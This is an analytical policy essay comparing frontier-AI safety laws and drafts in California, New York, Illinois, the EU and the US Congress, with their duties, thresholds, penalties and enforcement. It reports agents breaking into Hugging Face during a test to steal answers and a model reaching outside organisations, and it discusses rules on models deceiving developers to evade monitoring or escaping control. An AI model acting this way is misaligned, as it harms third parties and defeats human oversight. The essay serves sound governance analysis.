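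They also argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage safety systems or steal algorithmic secrets, and a dangerous capability may appear during training, long before anyone releases the model. A law that covers the company can address all of these risks. They compare this approach to financial regulation, where risky products change quickly and regulators supervise the bank or insurer that sells them.

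Newsom raised the obvious objection that a small company might build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about the most advanced systems, which they say only five to ten American firms can afford to build. That answer is reasonable for now, but a cheaper training method would weaken it. A company's size is also only a proxy for danger, although auditors can measure spending better than anyone can measure dangerous capabilities.

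### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

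The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 1047 had referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number.

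The central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the capability thresholds at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic, and how it tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
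- the risks of using its models internally, including a model that evades oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

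A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include actual catastrophes. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model also counts, but only if someone is killed or hurt. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

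The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The company may not prevent them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

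A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports and disclose incidents.

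### Promises that a court can enforce

SB 53 neither requires a developer to be careful nor prohibits the release of a dangerous model. "Due care" remains only in the opening findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on it. Ordinary negligence law still applies, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

The law adds a penalty for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Before 2026 these frameworks were voluntary, and a company that ignored its own mainly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue without proving that anyone suffered harm, that danger was imminent, or even that the company was careless. In that respect SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been.

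SB 53 gives developers some reason to write vague promises, because each company writes its own. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20 percent on a named biological weapons test until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. Another promises to "apply appropriate safeguards in light of its assessments". Both then release a dangerous model after a weekend of testing. The first has clearly broken the law, but the second can call an expert to testify that its safeguards were appropriate, which puts the attorney general back in the position of the FTC in the LabMD case. SB 1047 would have countered this incentive by requiring objective and specific protocols, but SB 53 has no such clause.

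SB 53 limits evasion in some ways. A developer would violate the law if its framework left out any of the ten subjects, and a vague plan may look bad beside a rival's detailed one. But a company can weaken a specific promise shortly before a release and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. SB 53 leaves three of the five parts of an enforceable limit to the developer: the thing measured, the threshold and the method. It supplies a consequence, and it relies mostly on published documents and whistleblowers for checking.

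### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature tried to keep a duty to be safe in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban instead of making it more specific.

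They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They replaced a test based on a company's spending on compute with SB 53's revenue test. That change seems like a mistake, because a well-funded company can spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested using spending as the measure for their own company-based trigger.

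Still, New York's law goes further than SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and they pay the cost of administering the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be in charge. The department wrote the cybersecurity regulation on which the FTC modelled its Safeguards Rule, so it has experience of turning general duties into specific ones. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power under the act as broad.

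The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the office to use that power to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. The standards would aim to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. The bill was in committee in June 2026.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadlines for incident reports and audits. An auditor can discover broken promises that outsiders may never see, but auditing a company's compliance with an undemanding framework will not make the framework stricter.

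| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required | Every year |

### Which bills become law

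*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with the EU's rules and the industry's own commitments, covering events up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding versions failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and it was also dropped from the RAISE Act.

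The pattern holds, but across only a few bills. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both passed their legislatures, and each bill's main obstacle was the governor. Lobbying also mattered. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry. Illinois is a partial exception because it kept the audits that California and New York had dropped.

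A law that copies industry practice is easier to pass and probably easier to obey, but it also copies the faults of that practice. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 assessment in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Congress could also override these state laws through federal preemption.

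### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said the rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

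OpenAI denied any violation, saying the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

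The dispute shows how a limit that a developer writes for itself can fail even when it looks fairly specific. OpenAI's framework set a threshold and a consequence for reaching it, but there was no agreed way to measure whether it had been reached, and OpenAI was interpreting its own wording after the event. A court would not have to accept that interpretation. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework, so an honest misreading may be no defence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

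A much more serious incident in July was not reportable. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, including one it had not released, when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

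At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. One reason, according to the committee's analysis, is that legislators in 2025 had narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which probably describes this case. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act defines an incident the same way as SB 53. The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

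OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to the commentator Goryachev. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 15 November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public, and of endangering it by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the charge of inadequate safeguards is closer to the duty of reasonable care in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

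## The European Union: a general duty in law, with the detail in a code

The European Union has enacted the kind of general safety duty that Newsom vetoed in California. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, and eventually to technical standards. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that breach this duty.

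### The duty and who owes it

Under the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, these developers must:

- evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes trying to make the models misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the development, release or use of the models;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers;
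- protect the models and the computers that hold them with adequate cybersecurity.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Under this definition, the impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

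"Mitigate" is arguably vaguer than "reasonable care". A company that takes reasonable care has done enough, but in ordinary speech a company mitigates a risk by reducing it even slightly. Article 55 does not specify how much the company must reduce the risk.

The Act is more exact about who owes the duty. It falls mainly on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, because the Act presumes that these models pose systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model has passed this threshold, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an article on the law firm WilmerHale's website. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*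 adds that the Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

The threshold is already becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duty would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider thresholds based on capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

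### What signing the code changes

A developer owes the Article 55 duties whether or not it signs the code. Signing affects how it can show that it has met them. European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the rule for general-purpose models, and *Article 55* repeats it for those with systemic risk. A developer has three options:

1. It can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is available.
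2. Once there is a harmonised standard, meaning a technical specification that European standards bodies write for use with EU law, it can follow that. The law then presumes that the developer complies, as far as the standard covers the duty.
3. It can do neither, and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The code gives companies weaker legal protection than a standard would. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore do everything in the code and still break the law, though it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for following a code it had approved.

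A company that does not sign the code has to design its own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. This burden is lighter than the North Sea operator's, because the company can release a model without waiting for approval. It still seems to be enough of an incentive to sign, since the Commission says most of the relevant developers have done so.

Harmonised standards may not add much precision for some time. The statute requires "standardised protocols" for evaluating these models, but Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* reports that there is no agreed methodology for doing so and that qualified evaluators are scarce.

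### From "mitigate" to a decision about one model

The code's safety and security chapter divides the work of assessing and mitigating systemic risk into steps:

1. The developer writes a safety framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.
2. It identifies the risks. Some are compulsory for every signatory, and the developer has to look for others as well. A Commission press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
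3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk. These are the P and L of the Hand formula, but the developer can express its estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".
4. It compares the results with criteria it has set for acceptable risk.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again. It may go ahead only when it has determined that the risks are acceptable.
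6. It explains the decision to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report.

The fourth step determines how strict the rest will be. For each compulsory risk, the developer must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, in case its tests underestimate the model or its safeguards fail. But the code does not specify where a tier should begin, and the margin need only be "appropriate".

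Suppose two developers run the same test of 100 simulated cyberattacks. One sets the tier at which a model needs extra safeguards at 30 successful attacks, and the other sets it at 70. Each allows a margin of 10, so they act at 20 and 60. If both then train a model that succeeds at 50, the first developer has to add safeguards before release, while the second can release its model as it is. Both have met the code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

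The AI Office can still challenge the second developer's choice, because the developer has to justify its criteria in the framework and the Office can find the justification inadequate. This gives the Commission more grounds for a challenge than California's attorney general has under SB 53, which does not require measurable thresholds. But the Commission would still have to argue that 70 is too high without a figure of its own to cite.

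Developers must fix their tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this an important safeguard because developers then cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the code lets a developer update its framework if it records what changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company could try to move its tier from 70 to 90, though the regulator would see the change and could ask whether the framework was still "state of the art".

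The chapter repeatedly uses the phrase "state of the art", or something like it, and requires frameworks, tests and risk estimates to meet at least that standard. As with the tugs without radios, a developer can fall short because its competitors have improved, even though the rule hasn't changed. Honest experts may also disagree about what counts as state of the art.

### Reports, outsiders and deadlines

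The Model Report must contain a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. A badly designed test is easier to spot from raw samples than from a summary. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model is released, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to send an update at least every six months.

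The report is close to a safety case, but the AI Office does not have to accept it before the model goes on sale. The model may already have millions of users by the time anyone finds that the report's argument is poor.

Outsiders check some of the developer's work. The Model Report must include any available reports from independent evaluators, and if no evaluator took part, the developer must show that it qualified for an exception. After release, signatories must normally give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer writes the criteria for choosing these evaluators, but it generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

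The chapter's most exact numbers are its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

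| Subject | What the code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Confirmed two weeks before release; reviewed at least once a year | When to run lighter tests during development |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins; the size of the safety margin |
| Model Report | Due by release; usually updated every six months for top models | The argument that the risks are acceptable |
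| Outside evaluators | At most 30 business days' delay to their findings | Which evaluators, and how many |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | How much detail suits the severity |

Nearly all the fixed numbers are deadlines. An official can tell whether a report is late by checking the date, but to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, they have to rely on the developer's own threshold or argue for a different one.

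### Industry's influence and the speed of revision

Critics often say that the companies had too much influence over a code meant to restrain them. The chairs were independent experts, but they revised the text over several rounds with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. The drafters dropped key performance indicators, the measurable targets by which an official could judge each commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained none and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

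That does not prove that lobbying removed the targets. The drafters wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and targets might have been arbitrary without an agreed way to test the models. But the companies had bargaining power regardless of what they said in meetings, because the code is voluntary. If the largest developers had refused to sign, the AI Office would have had to assess each one's "alternative means" of compliance separately.

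The final text still includes measures that a company would be unlikely to volunteer, such as unredacted reports to a regulator and outside access to a model without its usual safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, predicted that the code would probably make the companies' practices safer. Industry influence seems clearest in what the code leaves open, above all how much risk is acceptable.

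Defenders of this arrangement reply that the EU can revise a code faster than a statute. Drafting the code took nine months, while the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* points out that legislators added the rules for general-purpose models partway through the negotiations, in response to a technological shift, and set up institutions that could refine them later. The chairs proposed reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and guidance from the AI Office in between.

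Two years is a long time in AI, though, and statutes are not always slow to change. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it, roughly as long as it took to write the code. A code that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. Speed is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the Act, but it does not resolve the complaint about industry influence, because the same companies will comment on the next version of the code and can decline to sign it.

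### The Commission's powers

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began to apply have until August 2027 to comply, according to Dipshan's *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*.

The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

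A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 governs how the Commission uses these powers. It covers how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those are not enough. It may not have the staff to do much else. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people were working on AI safety shortly before enforcement began. The chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act.

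Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first formal requests for information within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests went to selected developers, whom the Commission did not name. In October Virkkunen said they covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape.

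By then the Commission was looking closely at OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any EU-based organisation.

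On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the duty cover a test?

Both break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew wider attention to the legal dispute over whether Article 55 applies to a model that escapes from a test.

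The case against applying Article 55 to unreleased models begins with the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that a "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market under their own name. If only providers of marketed models owe the duty, a developer owes nothing under Article 55 for a model it has kept in-house.

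On the other hand, Article 55 expressly covers risks from "development", and a developer can hardly mitigate those once development is over. The duty to notify the Commission also starts when a company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which is usually before release. Signatories to the code have accepted that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, though a voluntary code cannot extend the statute.

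Defenders of the exemption can coherently argue that these provisions concern models on their way to market, but a company could then avoid the duty altogether by keeping its most dangerous model for its own use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. She notes that OpenAI's own technical report attributed "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident to an internal-only research model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, found four ways to read the Act as covering models in internal use, but treated the scientific research exception as a complex obstacle.

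The Commission may have an easier argument against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI owed duties for any model already on the market, so the Commission could ask whether its risk assessment for such a model should have anticipated an escape. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI might still object that the break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone.

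The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face break-in but may not require reports of future incidents. California did not require a report of the break-in. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but a company whose unreleased model escapes next time might decide that it has no duty to do so.

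If the research exemption covers such tests, the EU would have to amend the Act to solve the problem. The Commission could not solve it by rewriting the code, because the code only describes how to meet duties that the Act already imposes.

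## The US Congress in 2026: a duty of care and a power to block models

In September 2026 three US senators tried to write a federal version of the duty of care that Newsom had vetoed in California. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Their draft would also have let the government stop a company from releasing a model, a power that California's law lacks. The talks stalled that month, before the senators had introduced a bill.

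Some other proposals in Congress are much more specific. One House bill would have officials write minimum standards for safety frameworks within 180 days.

### The terms of the draft

Senators had several reasons to act in September. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems over the summer, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month with a warning that AI might kill everyone. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes his resignation as a major reason for the talks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

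What outsiders know of the draft comes mostly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, gave the outline on 11 September, and Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a later Reuters report, added the second and third of these terms:

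1. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".
2. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
3. The secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products themselves.
4. The government could block the release of a model that it deemed unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
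5. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons.

Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable". The first two terms also describe slightly different duties. A duty to design products "with the goal" of preventing a catastrophe may be weaker than a duty to take reasonable steps, because a company can sincerely aim to prevent one and still do too little. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which duty the senators meant.

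They also described the risks differently. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, wanted government scientists to check for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. The summer's incidents were computer break-ins, so a law limited to biological and nuclear weapons would not have covered OpenAI's models when they attacked Hugging Face.

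### Three missing parts

Of the five parts of an enforceable limit, the Senate draft has two, at least in outline: someone who checks and a consequence.

The proposal's main strength is that the commerce secretary could demand evidence and send in testers, whereas California relies mainly on published documents and whistleblowers to check compliance. The Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers, so it would have some expertise to start with. For a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model, a blocked release is also a stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the reports do not mention fines.

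The Senate draft, as reported, does not specify what to measure, what threshold to apply or what test method to use. Suppose the secretary asks a developer for proof of reasonable steps against biological misuse, and the company sends 300 pages of test results. Government auditors then run their own tests and get useful answers about a dangerous virus in 4 of 100 attempts. The draft provides no basis for deciding whether 4 is too many, whether the auditors asked the right questions, or whether they should have measured something else, such as how much faster a novice works with the model's help. SB 53 leaves these three choices to the developer, while the Senate draft would apparently leave them to the secretary and then to a judge.

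The power to demand proof would shift the job of producing evidence to the developer. In that respect the draft resembles the North Sea safety case, except that a developer that gave a poor answer could presumably still release its model unless the government blocked it.

### Who waits for the court

A blocking order is easy to enforce because a company can hardly misunderstand an order not to release a named model. The order that the court rejected in LabMD was vaguer, since it required a "reasonable" programme. The difficulty is that the government must first justify a blocking order.

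Much therefore depends on whether an order to block a model takes effect while a court is deciding, which the reports leave open. Suppose the government objects to a planned release and the court takes three months to rule. If the order takes effect at once, the company loses three months of sales, even if it wins the case. If the government has to win first, the public has the model for three months before the court can block it. That is a particular problem when anyone can download the model's weights, because a later ruling can't retrieve the copies.

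Judges may also be hard to persuade. Courts blocked or struck down, in whole or in part, more than half of OSHA's emergency workplace standards, including one on asbestos, even though the agency had estimated how many lives it would save. The commerce secretary would have much less evidence about a model that nobody has used yet.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) fills in more of the missing parts than any other federal bill with a public text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is its sponsor. He had circulated a discussion draft in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), whose rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports closely tracked state law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three groups by their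 size over the previous 36 months:

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
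| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test goes some way towards the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But a company has to meet both tests to count as large, so one that had spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, the audit and the register.

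The bill also lets the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. These make dangerous models cheaper to train, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Unlike SB 53, the bill provides for minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days of enactment and review every year. If the regulations required precise commitments, a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague promise. The bill lists the subjects the regulations must cover but lets the Under Secretary decide what they require and how precisely.

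The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, have a harder job than the auditors. They must decide whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A verifier must report at least every six months, and its assessment includes models that the company uses only internally. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary.

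A developer's safeguards are defined as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The test resembles the Hand formula, but oddly, it weighs the whole model's benefits against its whole risk instead of assessing one precaution at a time.

Take a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

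1/100 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the benefits outweigh the risk and the safeguards pass. Now suppose that one more safeguard, costing $1 billion, would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm. The Hand formula requires it easily, but the bill's definition does not, because the model has already passed. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the definition allows. A regulator could repair this by asking about the next precaution as well as the total.

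The penalties have a gap too. A developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasts 100 days could cost up to $100 million. Under the verification section, the largest companies face this penalty if they fail to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to it or publish its reports. The section does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary whether the regulations specify when a company must correct a problem.

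The timetable also has a weak point. The duty to hire a verifier starts one year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence, and EPA's air programme suggests that work without a deadline can be delayed.

The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be thorough. The bill relies instead on the threat that verifiers will lose their licence, a threat that the adviser who approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it properly did not face. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate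 safeguards.

### Emergency orders and incident reports

Like the Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model, but the Act's text is available to examine. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic's October 2026 draft legislation refers to an imminent risk on the same scale.

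An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, so any delay would hurt the company and not the public. It would have to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", list the restrictions, and state what would lead the secretary to lift them. If the company could fix the problem, the order would have to specify how. These details would give a judge something definite to enforce. Unless it stated otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

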